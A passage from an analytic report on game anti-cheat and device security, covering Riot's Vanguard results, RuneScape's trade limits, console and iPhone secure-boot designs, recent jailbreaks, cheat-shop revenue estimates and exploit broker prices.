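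Riot brought its Vanguard system, with its kernel driver, to the game in May 2024. About three months later, mirageofpenguins reported the results.

| Measure | Before Vanguard | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier ranked games with a cheater | More than 10% | No separate figure |
| All ranked games with a cheater | Above 1% for nearly four years | About 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| Time bots spent playing | More than 1 million hours a day | Less than 5,000 hours a day |
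| Games a cheater played before a ban | More than 45 | Fewer than 10 |

The 10% figure covers only the best players, so it isn't directly comparable with the later 0.5%. For all ranked games, these figures show only that the rate at least halved. Riot can also count only the cheaters it recognises. But the lower level seems to have lasted, since Riot's figure for 2026, which also includes *Valorant*, was about 0.7%.

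Bot play fell by more than 99%, and the cause is clearer. Many bot farms ran the game on virtual machines, which Vanguard blocks. A computer without a valid Vanguard session can't connect to the game server, so Riot didn't need to recognise each bot. Riot also deleted 3.5 million unsold bot accounts, which left banned cheaters with fewer accounts to buy.

Some cheaters and bot operators looked for ways around Vanguard. Macs did not yet have it, so some operators moved their bots to virtual machines running macOS, and two developers of public scripts spent months rewriting their cheats for that system. Riot planned to add a version of Vanguard to the Mac game by the end of the year. On Windows, some cheaters switched to programs that read the screen.

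These replacements were weaker cheats. Riot compared cheaters' advantage over ordinary players on nine characters popular with script users, over the 60 days before and after the change. The advantage shrank slightly, although Riot had also adjusted the characters' strength, which may explain part of the drop. Switching tools cancelled only some of the gain from the change, because a cheater with a weaker tool does less harm.

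This defence required honest players to install a kernel driver, and those on Windows 11 also needed a working security chip. Linux players lost access, but Riot had counted only about 800 of them on a single day.

Riot reported that fewer than 0.01% of Vanguard's bans were false positives. Vanguard had banned over 175,000 accounts for cheating, so that would mean fewer than about 18 mistakes. But Riot counted only bans it had reversed because the software or behaviour it detected was not for cheating in *League of Legends*. It left out people whose accounts were stolen and used to cheat, and people who had bought banned hardware. The figure would also exclude any innocent player who failed to persuade Riot to reverse the ban.

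### Information the player's computer never receives

Vanguard tries to stop cheats from reading the game's memory. Riot can also keep valuable information out of that memory. In *League of Legends*, each team sees only the parts of the map near its own characters and structures, and a "fog of war" hides the rest. The server works out what a team can see and generally sends its players only that. This protects hidden positions even from a cheat that controls the kernel or reads the memory with an attached device.

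This works less well in *Valorant*, where players see through their character's eyes. Koskinas notes that the server of a fast tactical shooter cannot hide everything.

Because messages take time to reach players, the server has to send an opponent's position slightly before he comes into view, and a cheat can display it as soon as it arrives. Suppose a message takes a tenth of a second to arrive and an opponent is running towards a corner at five metres a second. If the server waited until he came into view, he would already be half a metre past the corner when he appeared on the player's screen, and the player would have less time to react. Players also need to hear nearby footsteps from the right direction, which gives away more about where opponents are. A short delay matters less in *League of Legends*, where players look down on the map from above and fights usually take longer.

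In *League of Legends* too, a company can close the route to hidden information completely and still have a serious cheating problem, because a script that dodges a visible attack uses only what the player is allowed to see. The server already controlled the game when scripts became common, but it could do little about them.

### When closing a route cost too much

Gold sellers in *RuneScape*, an online role-playing game from the British company Jagex, used bots to collect the game's currency and sold it for real money, which was against the rules. Some paid for the bots' memberships with stolen credit cards, leaving Jagex to deal with the disputed payments. Jagex banned the bots' accounts, but the sellers could open new ones.

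Jagex then tried to stop sellers from delivering the gold. A seller has to give a customer something valuable and receive almost nothing in the game in return. In December 2007 Jagex removed open combat from the Wilderness, an area where players could hand over their possessions by losing fights on purpose. In January 2008 it limited how unequal a trade between players could be.

These rules did not depend on identifying gold sellers, and they were hard to get round. But a gift to a friend looks the same as a delivery to a customer, so the limits blocked both. Players could no longer be generous to newcomers, and they lost the risk of fighting in the Wilderness, which many had enjoyed. Players protested inside the game, and some left.

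Around the start of 2011, Jagex asked players whether to bring back free trade and the old Wilderness. About 1.2 million votes were cast, 91% of them in favour, and Jagex restored both on 1 February. Players knew what they had lost but could not easily see how many bots the limits had kept out, so the vote may have understated the limits' benefits. Bots became a serious problem again, and in October Jagex announced that it had banned 1.5 million of them in one day.

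In 2013 Jagex gave players a legal way to buy gold. It began selling "bonds" for real money. A player can trade a bond to another player for gold, and the recipient can exchange it for membership. Bonds competed with the gold sellers without stopping friends from giving each other gifts.

### Why displacement varied so much

The amount of displacement depended mainly on what attackers could use instead.

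| Change | Where attackers went | How good the replacement was |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRun restricted | Another flaw that let worms spread by USB stick | Poor, because a repair was already available |
| Macros blocked | Other file types, and later other tricks | Good, because the same emails could carry them |
| Android's new languages | Unknown, but researchers reported more flaws of other kinds | Unclear |
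| Vanguard against bots | Macs | Poor at first, with a Mac version of Vanguard planned |
| Vanguard against scripts | Programs that read the screen, and Macs | Usable, but screen readers played worse |
| *RuneScape*'s trade limits | No well-measured replacement | Unclear, and Jagex reopened the old route |

An AutoRun worm needed a way to start itself on a new computer without anyone's help, and few existed, whereas a criminal with a malicious document needed only a file that somebody would open. Blocking macros removed just one of many suitable file types, so it led to more displacement than blocking AutoRun did, even though attackers almost completely stopped using macros. A defender can sometimes predict displacement by asking what the attacker needs and how many other ways there are to get it.

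### Closing a route and detecting its use

A defender can close a route without having to tell good programs from bad ones. When Windows stopped automatically running programs from USB sticks, it blocked even worms that no antivirus company had ever seen. Cohen's proof that no virus detector can be perfect does not limit this defence, because it does not depend on detecting viruses. But closing a route also blocks legitimate uses, which was a small loss with AutoRun and an unacceptable one in *RuneScape*.

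Detection leaves the feature available and acts only against people who seem to abuse it. Its mistakes harm individuals, such as a player who wrongly loses an account. Attackers can also learn from it, since every ban is a sign to the cheat's developer that the cheat may have been detected.

Blocking a cheat on the player's computer can reveal even more, because the cheat's developer can try small changes until one works. When that is a risk, Vanguard lets the cheat run, and Riot's servers ban the player later. The delay depends on how sophisticated the cheat is and how obvious the cheater is to other players. By mid-2024, most cheaters in *League of Legends* played fewer than ten games before a ban, and mirageofpenguins said the delay was mostly deliberate.

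Delaying bans can reduce the share of time that a cheat goes undetected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Riot takes five days to detect a new version of a cheat, and the developer takes two days to replace it once he knows that Riot has detected it. If Riot bans customers immediately, he releases a new version every seven days, and the cheat goes undetected for five of them. If delayed bans keep him from learning of the detection for another ten days, each version lasts 17 days but still goes undetected for only five. During the other 12 days, however, each customer can spoil a few games before Riot bans them.

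Closing a route needs much less secrecy. Microsoft announced the AutoRun change almost two years before sending it to most computers, and worms still had no equally good replacement. Announcing the macro block may even have helped, because criminals began to abandon macros before the block was complete. Riot can explain in public how the fog of war works without making it easier to defeat.

A defender can close a route only if it controls the layer involved and honest users don't need that route. A game has to send players the positions of opponents they are supposed to see, so Riot still has to detect programs that aim at those opponents for the player. According to mirageofpenguins, the best models that used only the input reaching the server caught around 30 to 50% of aiming cheats, and cheats that only displayed hidden information were almost impossible to detect that way.

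## Comparing open PCs with consoles, phones and cloud services

A PC game company has to protect its software on a machine that the player controls and whose parts come from several manufacturers. On consoles and iPhones, by contrast, one company designs the hardware, writes the operating system and decides which programs can run. If contests escalate mainly because users control their machines, they should stop escalating on these devices.

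### How a sealed machine starts

Consoles and phones check their own software every time they start. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) describes how the iPhone does this, and the Xbox One follows the same basic design:

1. The processor contains a small program that is a permanent part of the chip. It runs first, and nobody can change it, including the maker.
2. This program checks that the next one is the maker's own, unaltered version, and only then lets it run.
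3. Each stage checks the one after it, up to the operating system, which runs only approved applications.
4. The maker can replace every stage except the first by sending an update. If an old version has a flaw, the maker can revoke it, and the machine then refuses to go back to it.

Windows computers with Secure Boot do some of this too, and Windows can now report which drivers have loaded. But Microsoft left part of the BlackLotus repair to administrators. A console maker knows exactly what software each of its machines needs, so it can revoke an old version everywhere at once. PCs also depend on parts that Microsoft does not make. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* describes how some makers' memory modules undermined Windows' strongest protections until Microsoft released mitigations in April 2026.

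### Twelve years of the Xbox One

3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a talk by Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who helped design the security of the Xbox One. Chen treated the console's owner as the likely attacker. Companies often sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. An owner might also want to cheat online.

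The console's designers trusted only the main processor, because its circuits are too small for an ordinary owner to alter at a reasonable cost. They assumed an attacker could read or replace everything else, including the disk and the memory. Each secret key is available only during the start-up stage that needs it. Restarting the console returns it to approved software.

They aimed to make hacking a console cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600, rather than to stop everyone. Someone who wanted to copy only a few games would then do better to buy them.

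That aim is hard to meet if one person can find a flaw and share it with everyone else. In a hypothetical case where finding a flaw costs $100,000 and a million owners can then use it for free, the cost is ten cents per console. The design therefore also limits what an attacker gains from one success. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), each layer has its own protection and the keys change between versions, so breaking one version does not let the attacker read or run later ones.

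*Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) claims that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had lasted almost six years without this happening. This overstates the PlayStation 4's record. According to Kotaku, people considered it jailbroken by 2016, meaning that the maker's restrictions could be removed so that it ran unapproved software. 3mdeb reports that Chen also described a group who bought several Xbox One consoles, took the chips apart layer by layer and broke some of the protections. The Xbox One was uncracked only in the sense that nobody had published an attack that other owners could use.

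In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack on the Xbox One's first start-up program, which gave him control of everything that loads after it. Microsoft cannot repair the flaw, because that program is part of the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the attack as the first to succeed against this layer, after roughly 12 years.

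The attack has little practical effect. It works only on the original 2013 model and requires physical work on the console, and each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. The slide deck *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) lists protection against such physical attacks as a feature of the later Xbox One X. Microsoft had also replaced the whole Xbox One family in 2020, so there was no public break during the console's commercial life.

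### The PlayStation 5 and the cost of repeating an attack

Sony controls the PlayStation 5 as closely as Microsoft controls the Xbox, but its contest with hackers has not settled. In September 2026 hackers released a jailbreak called Relapse. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* reports that the jailbreak takes less than a minute and lets the console run pirated copies of new games.

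| Date in 2026 | Move |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Sony releases system version 14.00, on which Relapse does not work |
| About 29 September | Hackers release Relapse for most earlier versions |
| October | Sony releases version 14.10 and requires it for online features |
| 19 October | A hacker posts a video that appears to show a jailbreak of 14.10 |
| 21 October | Sony releases version 14.20 |

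Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, expects Sony to keep fighting PS5 jailbreaks indefinitely unless something changes. So far, the conflict has mostly been a cycle of jailbreaks and repairs. It would escalate if Sony responded with something more intrusive, such as making consoles check online that the player owns each game.

Relapse differs from the Xbox One attack mainly in how easily it can be repeated. Gaasedelen's method requires each owner to do difficult hardware work, whereas Relapse runs as software. Sony can repair the software, but only on consoles that install the update, and TechSpot reports that most PlayStation 5 consoles on sale at the time still had vulnerable versions.

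Sony has more power over cheats than over piracy because a cheater in an online match has to connect to Sony, which can then require the latest system software, while a pirate can play alone offline. A jailbreak can therefore be a serious problem for game publishers through piracy while doing much less damage to online matches.

### Fewer jailbreaks, but expensive spyware

In the iPhone's early years, a jailbreak for each new version of its operating system, iOS, was almost certain to appear eventually. Owners used jailbreaks to add features or install applications that Apple had not approved. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that jailbreaks had since almost disappeared.

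A jailbreak that appeared in August 2026 shows how limited public jailbreaks had become. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026), it came 326 days after the release of iOS 26 and worked on only the first two versions. It also needed an A12 or A13 chip, which Apple introduced in 2018 and 2019. Owners of suitable phones could use it only if they had avoided updates for most of a year. Those who had updated could not simply reinstall an older version, because Apple decides which versions a phone can install.

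*New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* (Mendes, 2026) reports a flaw in the permanent start-up program of both chips. Apple can protect later phones by changing the chip, but it can't change the chips it has already sold, so those stay vulnerable for the same reason as the original Xbox One.

Spyware has proved harder to remove. In September 2025, Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* said that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded, and that the only attacks Apple saw on the core system came from "mercenary spyware", which companies sell to governments for use against chosen people. By May 2026, two kits for attacking iPhones, Coruna and DarkSword, had leaked. A leak can give an expensive attack to people who could never have developed it.

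Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection Apple announced in 2025, targets the same memory-safety flaws that Google has been reducing in Android. Apple's newest chips check memory use while programs run, which makes flaws that remain in the code harder to exploit.

Apple tested the protection against spyware attacks from the previous three years and concluded, according to CyberScoop, that it would make attacks "significantly more expensive and difficult to develop and maintain". ElcomSoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's tool for extracting data from phones works on older chips but fails on the generation with the new protection. ElcomSoft sells the tool, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure. But this is only one product, and other differences in the new chips may explain why it fails.

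Both tests used existing attacks against a new defence, but a full time-shift experiment also needs new attacks. The security company Calif has supplied some. Calif says its researchers found two flaws in Apple's Mac software on 25 April 2026 and had a working attack by 1 May, with the protection switched on. They used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to help find the flaws and develop the attack, although getting past the new protection also took human expertise. The attack had to start from an ordinary user account on the Mac, so it was less powerful than one that breaks into a phone from outside.

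By October, Calif had demonstrated a jailbreak on an iPhone 18 Pro, again with help from AI models. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) describes it as the first since iOS 9 to survive a restart on current Apple hardware. Apple responded with an update, but MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) reports that in November Calif showed a phone that seemed to stay jailbroken after installing iOS 27.2. The phone was in Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits some features for extra protection.

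The update may still have been useful despite that video, because an attacker who already controls a phone may be able to survive an update that keeps him out of other phones. Calif had also not released a public tool. The new protection stops at least some old attacks, but specialists can write new ones that work, so both sides are still improving. The iPhone contest looks fairly settled for ordinary criminals and hobbyists, but not for attackers who have specialists and a strong reason to pay them.

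### What a sealed machine still has to let through

A player must be able to see the game and control it. Cheats can use both channels without breaking any protection inside the machine.

Some console players use input adapters, which make a mouse and keyboard look like an approved controller without running unapproved software on the console. Many shooters help controller players aim, because a thumbstick is less precise than a mouse. An adapter gives the player both the mouse's precision and the game's help. Some adapters also make small movements automatically, for instance to cancel a gun's recoil.

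Console makers can check that a controller was made by an approved company, and in 2023 Microsoft began to block unauthorised accessories on Xbox. However, this check does not show whether a person or a program is choosing the movements, and a strict block risks excluding disabled players who need unusual controllers. Ubisoft chose a milder response for its shooter *Rainbow Six Siege* in 2023. When the game detects a mouse connected through an adapter, it delays the player's input, which removes much of the advantage. Players who are wrongly flagged have a worse match but keep their accounts.

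Programs that read the screen are a similar problem. On a sealed console, the program has to run on another device that receives the picture, which makes cheating less convenient and more expensive. The console maker cannot remove the picture, because the player needs to see it.

Cloud gaming seals the machine more completely, because the game runs in a data centre on a computer the cheater never touches. The player's device receives video and sends back button presses.

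| What the cheat uses | Open PC | Console | Cloud gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game program | Often within reach | Within reach only if someone breaks the console's protections | Out of reach on the company's server |
| Hidden positions in memory | Often within reach | Within reach only if someone breaks the console's protections | Never sent to the player |
| The picture on the screen | Available | Available | Available |
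| The player's input | Available | Available | Available |

In *Valorant*, the fog of war can't keep every hidden position off the player's device, because the server has to send some positions early. Cloud gaming solves this problem by drawing the picture on the server and sending only what the player should see, so a cheat that reads the device's memory finds no hidden positions.

The drawback of cloud gaming is delay. When a player turns in a game running on their own PC, the computer redraws the view at once. If messages take 40 milliseconds each way between the player and a cloud server, the player waits at least 80 milliseconds to see the result, plus the time needed to compress and display the video. Competitive players notice delays of that size.

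A program that reads the video and aims for the player still works in cloud gaming. It is even harder to detect there, because the company cannot scan a device that only plays video and has to rely on the player's input, which Riot found to be weak evidence on its own. Moving every shooter to the cloud would therefore remove cheats that show hidden opponents, but it could make some aiming cheats harder to catch.

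### Other reasons for the difference

Collins and colleagues consider cheats notably less common on consoles than on PCs, but give no figures. They point out that console cheats are harder to build and that console players seem less interested in serious competition. If console players are less interested, some of the gap would remain even if consoles were as open as PCs.

The Xbox One may also have attracted fewer attackers. Kotaku notes that the PlayStation 4 sold twice as many units, so a jailbreak for it had more potential users. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, add that pirates and cheaters could use the PC versions of Xbox games instead, and that the console's official developer mode let hobbyists run their own programs. These are opinions, but the history of the first Xbox gives them some support. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*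 explains that Microsoft used the same security system to stop pirates, hobbyists and people who wanted to run Linux, which gave all three groups a reason to attack it. The Xbox One's developer mode gave some people in these groups what they wanted without an attack, much as *RuneScape*'s bonds gave players a legal way to buy gold.

Demand for iPhone jailbreaks has fallen as well. Apple added many of the features people once jailbroke their phones to get, and European Union rules have forced it to allow other app stores in the EU. In *La renaissance du jailbreak*, Bada (2026) asks who still needs a jailbreak now that the EU has partly opened up the iPhone.

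There is also less public evidence about sealed machines. A researcher who finds an iPhone flaw can sell it for a high price instead of publishing it, so working attacks may still exist in a year with no public jailbreak. Phone owners also struggle to check for spyware, because the protections that keep attackers out of the system limit what owners can inspect.

The long quiet periods may be a poor guide to the future. Mirchandani (2026) reports in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that OpenAI's coding tool Codex helped hackers jailbreak Nintendo's newest console, although the jailbreak still had limitations. Together with Calif's work, this suggests that AI is making flaws easier to find, even on machines whose makers control every part. Barr reported in October that Microsoft's newer Xbox Series consoles had not yet come under similar attack. He credits Microsoft's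 friendlier treatment of players, but the consoles' security design may matter just as much.

### What closure costs

A console's approval system can keep out competitors as well as cheats. XboxDevWiki argues that Microsoft wanted to stop unlicensed software on the first Xbox partly to protect its income from games and partly to keep rival browsers and media players off the console. Users cannot easily tell these motives apart, because the same system serves all of them.

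Owners lose control over things they have bought. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) explains that US law generally forbids people to break a device's software protections, even if they own the device, with exemptions that officials review every three years. SlashGear's *Can You Jailbreak iOS 26?* notes that iPhone owners who disliked iOS 26 could not return to the previous system once Apple had stopped allowing it.

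Locking down the iPhone also limits security researchers. Corellium's *Why iOS Jailbreaking Is Over* complains that without jailbreaks, testers can no longer inspect what an application stores or does on a real iPhone. Corellium sells virtual iPhones for this kind of testing, so it benefits from making the problem sound serious, but the same restriction also affects people trying to find spyware. Apple may be loosening it. In September 2026, Calif found Endpoint Security, a system that security products already use on Macs, in a test version of iOS 27.2, and asked whether antivirus software was coming to the iPhone.

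## What attackers pay and earn: cheat prices, lawsuits and arrests

A defence that attackers can get past may still cost them money. In the economic models, attackers give up when an attack costs more than it brings in, so prices and earnings should show how close they are to giving up. Most malware developers keep these figures secret, but cheat sellers run public websites that take credit cards, publish customer reviews and show which products are working.

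Criminal markets often lack effective rules. According to *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), this can hinder fair trading and threaten the market's existence. The cheat trade seems to have overcome this problem. Collins and colleagues found no scams or malware on the popular cheat sites they studied, and think this is because sellers can earn much more from regular subscribers than from scamming customers.

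### What eighty cheat shops earn

Collins and colleagues, who work at the universities of Birmingham and Warwick, studied 80 sites that mostly operate in Europe and North America. None publishes its accounts, so the researchers estimated revenue with a formula:

monthly revenue = average monthly price × visits per month × share of visits that lead to a sale

Researchers estimated the monthly revenue of cheat-selling sites from their prices and their estimated traffic for August to October 2023, assuming that 0.7 to 4% of visits ended in a purchase, as at ordinary online shops. Sky Cheats, one of the larger sites, had about 197,000 visits a month and charged an average of $92, so its estimated revenue was between $128,000 and $730,000 a month.

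For all 80 sites combined, the formula gives $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of visitors buy a cheat.

The researchers checked the formula in three ways, and the results suggest that the true figure is in the upper part of the range or above it. Sky Cheats had 1,681 customers online in its chat group at one moment, when the formula predicted between 1,045 and 5,971 customers in total. Another seller, Cheat Army, had 1,188 online. The paper compares this with the same range, but Cheat Army had far fewer visitors, and its own traffic gives a range of only about 220 to 1,240. In the third check, payment records that the game company Bungie obtained in a lawsuit showed that a site called Veteran Cheats had sold 5,848 cheats for the shooter *Destiny 2* over 19 months, more than the formula's maximum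 of 3,699.

SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026) reports a much larger estimate from the game security company Intorqa, which valued cheat subscriptions at $3.5 billion a year and related services, such as tools for escaping hardware bans, at another $5 billion. Intorqa put the average price at $34 a month. At that price, $3.5 billion would require about 8.6 million year-round subscribers, roughly 50 times the highest estimate from the 80 sites.

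The estimates differ partly because Intorqa included mobile games and online role-playing games. But Intorqa attributes 61% of the subscriptions to shooters and similar games, and those alone come to about $2.1 billion. Intorqa based its estimate partly on ban counts, which are a poor measure of the number of cheaters. It also sells game companies information about the cheat market, so it benefits if the market looks large. The Birmingham estimate is probably too low for the whole world because it leaves out Asian sites, private sales and free cheats, but its method is much easier to check.

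Earlier figures for single sellers are closer to the Birmingham estimate. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011) cites an estimate that developers earned $15,000 to $50,000 a month from one type of cheat for one game. In PC Gamer's *Hacks! An investigation into the million-dollar business of video game cheating*, an employee of a large seller said his site made about $1.25 million a year, mostly from customers paying $10.95 a month, which would take about 9,500 customers. A colleague called the $1.25 million a little inflated.

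### Fourteen tests on eleven games

Collins and colleagues ran 14 tests on each of 11 popular shooters to find out whether better defences make cheats more expensive. Two tests checked whether the company bans accounts and computers. The rest examined how well it disguises the game's files and whether its defence reacts to altered files, code injected into the game, tools for studying the game, or unapproved code in the kernel. The researchers used harmless code and gave each defence up to two full matches to respond.

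They then ranked the games, taking into account how severely each company punished a detected attempt. *Valorant* came first and *Fortnite* second. *Counter-Strike 2*, *Team Fortress 2* and *Battlefield 1* came last.

A kernel driver did not guarantee a good result. *Call of Duty: Warzone* has one that detected none of the kernel tests. *Overwatch 2* has no kernel driver but still ranked above *Warzone* and *Apex Legends*, partly because it bans players for lighter offences and requires a new phone number for each account.

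The researchers compared this ranking with prices on 21 sites and with 37 days of status reports from nine sites. They measured each relationship with a correlation, which ranges from −1 (one thing falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (both rise together).

| Compared with the strength of the defence | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average price of a cheat | 0.948 |
| Share of time that cheats were available | −0.765 |
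| Number of players | 0.023 |

Cheats for better-defended games cost more and were out of service more often, but the sites sold cheats for all 11 games. A cheat's price was only weakly correlated with the game's number of players (−0.101). Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* that cheaters "have to pay a lot more" where defences are stronger.

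### The price of a month that works

The cost of a usable month is the cheat's monthly price divided by the share of days on which it works, so a customer whose cheat works only half the time in effect pays double.

The 21 sites charged about $53 a month on average. The table uses that price for every game to show the effect of availability alone.

| Game | Rank of its defence | Average availability | Cost of a usable month at $53 |
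|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | 1 | 50% | $106 |
| *Fortnite* | 2 | 69.8% | $76 |
| *Battlefield 2042* | 3 | 87.7% | $60 |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | 8 | 72.4% | $73 |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | Joint 9 | 86.2% | $61 |
| *Battlefield 1* | 11 | 98% | $54 |

If cheats for both games had the same price, a usable month of cheating would cost about 72% more in *Valorant* than in *Counter-Strike 2*, because *Valorant* cheats are available less of the time. The correlation with price suggests that the real gap is wider. At hypothetical prices of $80 for a *Valorant* cheat and $40 for a *Counter-Strike 2* cheat, a usable month would cost $160 in *Valorant* and $46 in *Counter-Strike 2*.

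A careful buyer could do better than these averages. For every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, at least one cheat was available for the whole period, so someone who chose the right *Valorant* cheat would have lost no days. A seller might also extend subscriptions to make up for lost time. But the calculation leaves out the cost of new accounts and hardware after a ban, which may be the larger expense in a game with strong defences.

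### How much the correlations prove

Eleven games is a very small sample, and some of them share a defence. *Fortnite*, *Apex Legends* and *The Finals* all use Easy Anti-Cheat, and two of the three weakest use Valve's VAC.

The link with availability also depends on the games at the two ends of the ranking. Among the six in the middle, cheats for the better-defended games were generally available more often. *Battlefield 2042* had the best defence of the six and the highest cheat availability, while *Warzone* ranked lowest on both. These figures therefore suggest that cheats are available less often for games with very strong defences than for those with very weak ones, but not that a modest improvement puts cheats out of service.

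The link with price is much stronger and would be hard to explain by chance, but something else could affect both the price and the defence. For example, players of a game with serious competitions may pay more to win, and its owner may spend more on protecting it. The researchers found that a game's popularity does not explain the price, but that does not rule this out, because a popular game can have many players who care little about winning.

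The tests also covered only defences on the player's computer. *Counter-Strike 2* relies partly on servers that analyse how people play, so its overall protection may be better than its rank suggests. Still, *AntiCheatPT* (2025) describes the performance of Valve's anti-cheat measures as poor.

Changes within one game are better evidence of cause and effect, because the game's players and popularity change little from day to day. After a small update to *The Finals*, half of the cheats the researchers were following went out of service within a day. A few days later, a larger update that included changes to the anti-cheat policy took five cheats offline for two to seven days. Updates can therefore interrupt cheating, but a developer has to keep making them, much as Riot found over its winter holidays.

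### When cheat sellers need copy protection

Cheat sellers also face the man-at-the-end problem. Some of their customers would rather copy a cheat than pay for it, so some sellers built in copy protection that checks for payment. This was the check that VAC was looking for in 2014. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Gabe Newell Responds To Valve Anti-Cheat Spying Rumours* describes it as poetic that the sellers were putting software to stop cheats inside their own cheats.

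VAC searched for the payment check only on computers where it had already found a cheat in the kernel. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Valve Says Its Anti-cheat System Doesn't Spy on Users*, fewer than one computer in a thousand triggered this search, and Valve was banning 570 cheaters as a result.

PC Gamer paid another seller $10.95 a month that year. At that price, 570 customers bring in about $6,200 a month. A seller with a million-dollar business would have survived losing all of them. Valve also had to spend time developing a method that worked for only 13 days.

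Gabe Newell, Valve's president, did not expect any single method to end cheating. He said Valve's goal was to make cheats "more expensive for cheaters and cheat creators than the economic benefits" they could expect. He also thought sellers could respond more cheaply than by writing better cheats. Techdirt's *Valve* (2014) quotes his suggestion that they could attack players' trust in VAC, Valve's anti-cheat system, by spreading alarming rumours about privacy. Sellers would not have to beat a defence that players refused to accept. However, some players had honest objections to the checks, and Newell gave no evidence that sellers had started the rumours.

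### What brokers offer for a way into a phone

Attacks on phones sell for much higher prices. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the maker does not yet know about. Brokers buy zero-day exploits and resell them, usually to governments.

In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take control of an iPhone remotely. Fortune (2015) described this as the largest known prize of its type but could not tell whether it was a publicity stunt. In 2018 its rival Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for attacks on iPhones and Android phones, according to Vice's *Startup Offers $3 Million to Anyone Who Can Hack the iPhone*. By 2024 Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone attacks, 9to5Mac reported. In August 2025 a new company in the United Arab Emirates offered up to $20 million for a way to break into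 a phone by text message (Red Hot Cyber, *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions*, 2025).

In *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, Schneier quotes an explanation that fits these figures: demand was growing and the targets were becoming harder to break into. Only the second reason concerns defences. If more governments want to spy on phones, prices can rise even when phones are no more secure.

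Paganini (2019) reports that in September 2019 Zerodium raised its top offer for Android attacks to $2.5 million, above the $2 million it offered for the iPhone, and cut its offer for iPhone attacks that need the victim to click once. This helps to separate the two explanations, because a general rise in demand should have raised both offers. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggests that improvements in Android's security and the release of Android 10 were possible reasons for the higher Android price.

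Public offers are also poor evidence of what anyone pays. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million, far more than its rivals' published prices. According to SecurityWeek, its chief executive told TechCrunch that the rivals had not updated their lists and were probably paying more than those lists suggested. Other offers may be worth nothing. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) describes a company that advertised million-dollar payments and was owned by convicted felons with a history of running fake intelligence companies.

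*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) therefore separates such offers from prices with better evidence. One of its better-supported examples is the $900,000 paid for the attack used on the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. This price is far below the largest offers, but it is not comparable to them because it bought access to one older phone that investigators already had.

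Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a flaw is worth what a particular buyer can gain from using it, minus the costs of finding it, turning it into a working attack and keeping that attack working. Frequent updates reduce that value because the attack may soon stop working. ForkLog reported that faster updates from Apple and Google had shortened the useful life of exploits and increased the risks for exploit brokers. A buyer who wants permanent access has to keep buying new exploits, so the cost of a year's spying can rise even if the price of each exploit does not.

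Attacks on flaws that the maker has already repaired are far cheaper. Trend Micro found that buyers on criminal forums typically offered $2,000 for an attack on a known flaw and over $10,000 for one on an unknown flaw. Sellers could keep offering these attacks for months or years after the repair, because many computers never receive it. Making new attacks expensive therefore protects only people who install updates.

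Software makers can also compete for the flaws by paying people who report them. In C4ISRNET's *Why the market for zero-day vulnerabilities on the dark web is vanishing* (2018), security specialists credited these payments with helping to slow sales on criminal markets. But the finders of an iPhone flaw described in Antipov's *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (2026) rented it out instead of telling Apple. Renting lets finders earn from the same flaw several times, so a single reward from the maker has to be larger to compete.

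A high price also protects ordinary people only until the exploit leaks. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) reports that criminals now use advanced iPhone spyware once reserved for governments and account for most of the detections in a recent security report.

As AI makes flaws easier to find, a price from 2024 may no longer show how hard it is to break into a phone. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that publicly recorded flaws were running more than 46% above the forecast for 2026, partly because of discoveries made with AI. This rise does not necessarily help attackers, because defenders can fix reported flaws.

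### Suing the sellers

Because cheat shops are easy to find, a game company can try suing them. Most countries have no law against selling cheats, though China and South Korea do, so companies elsewhere usually argue that a cheat infringes the copyright in their game. Courts have not always agreed. Nintendo lost such a case in 1992 over the Game Genie, a device that let players change the rules of its games.

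Blizzard, which makes *Overwatch*, sued a German cheat seller called Bossland, but a German court sided with Bossland. Blizzard then sued in the United States, where Bossland did not defend itself. In 2017 the US court awarded Blizzard about $8 million, and Bossland closed.

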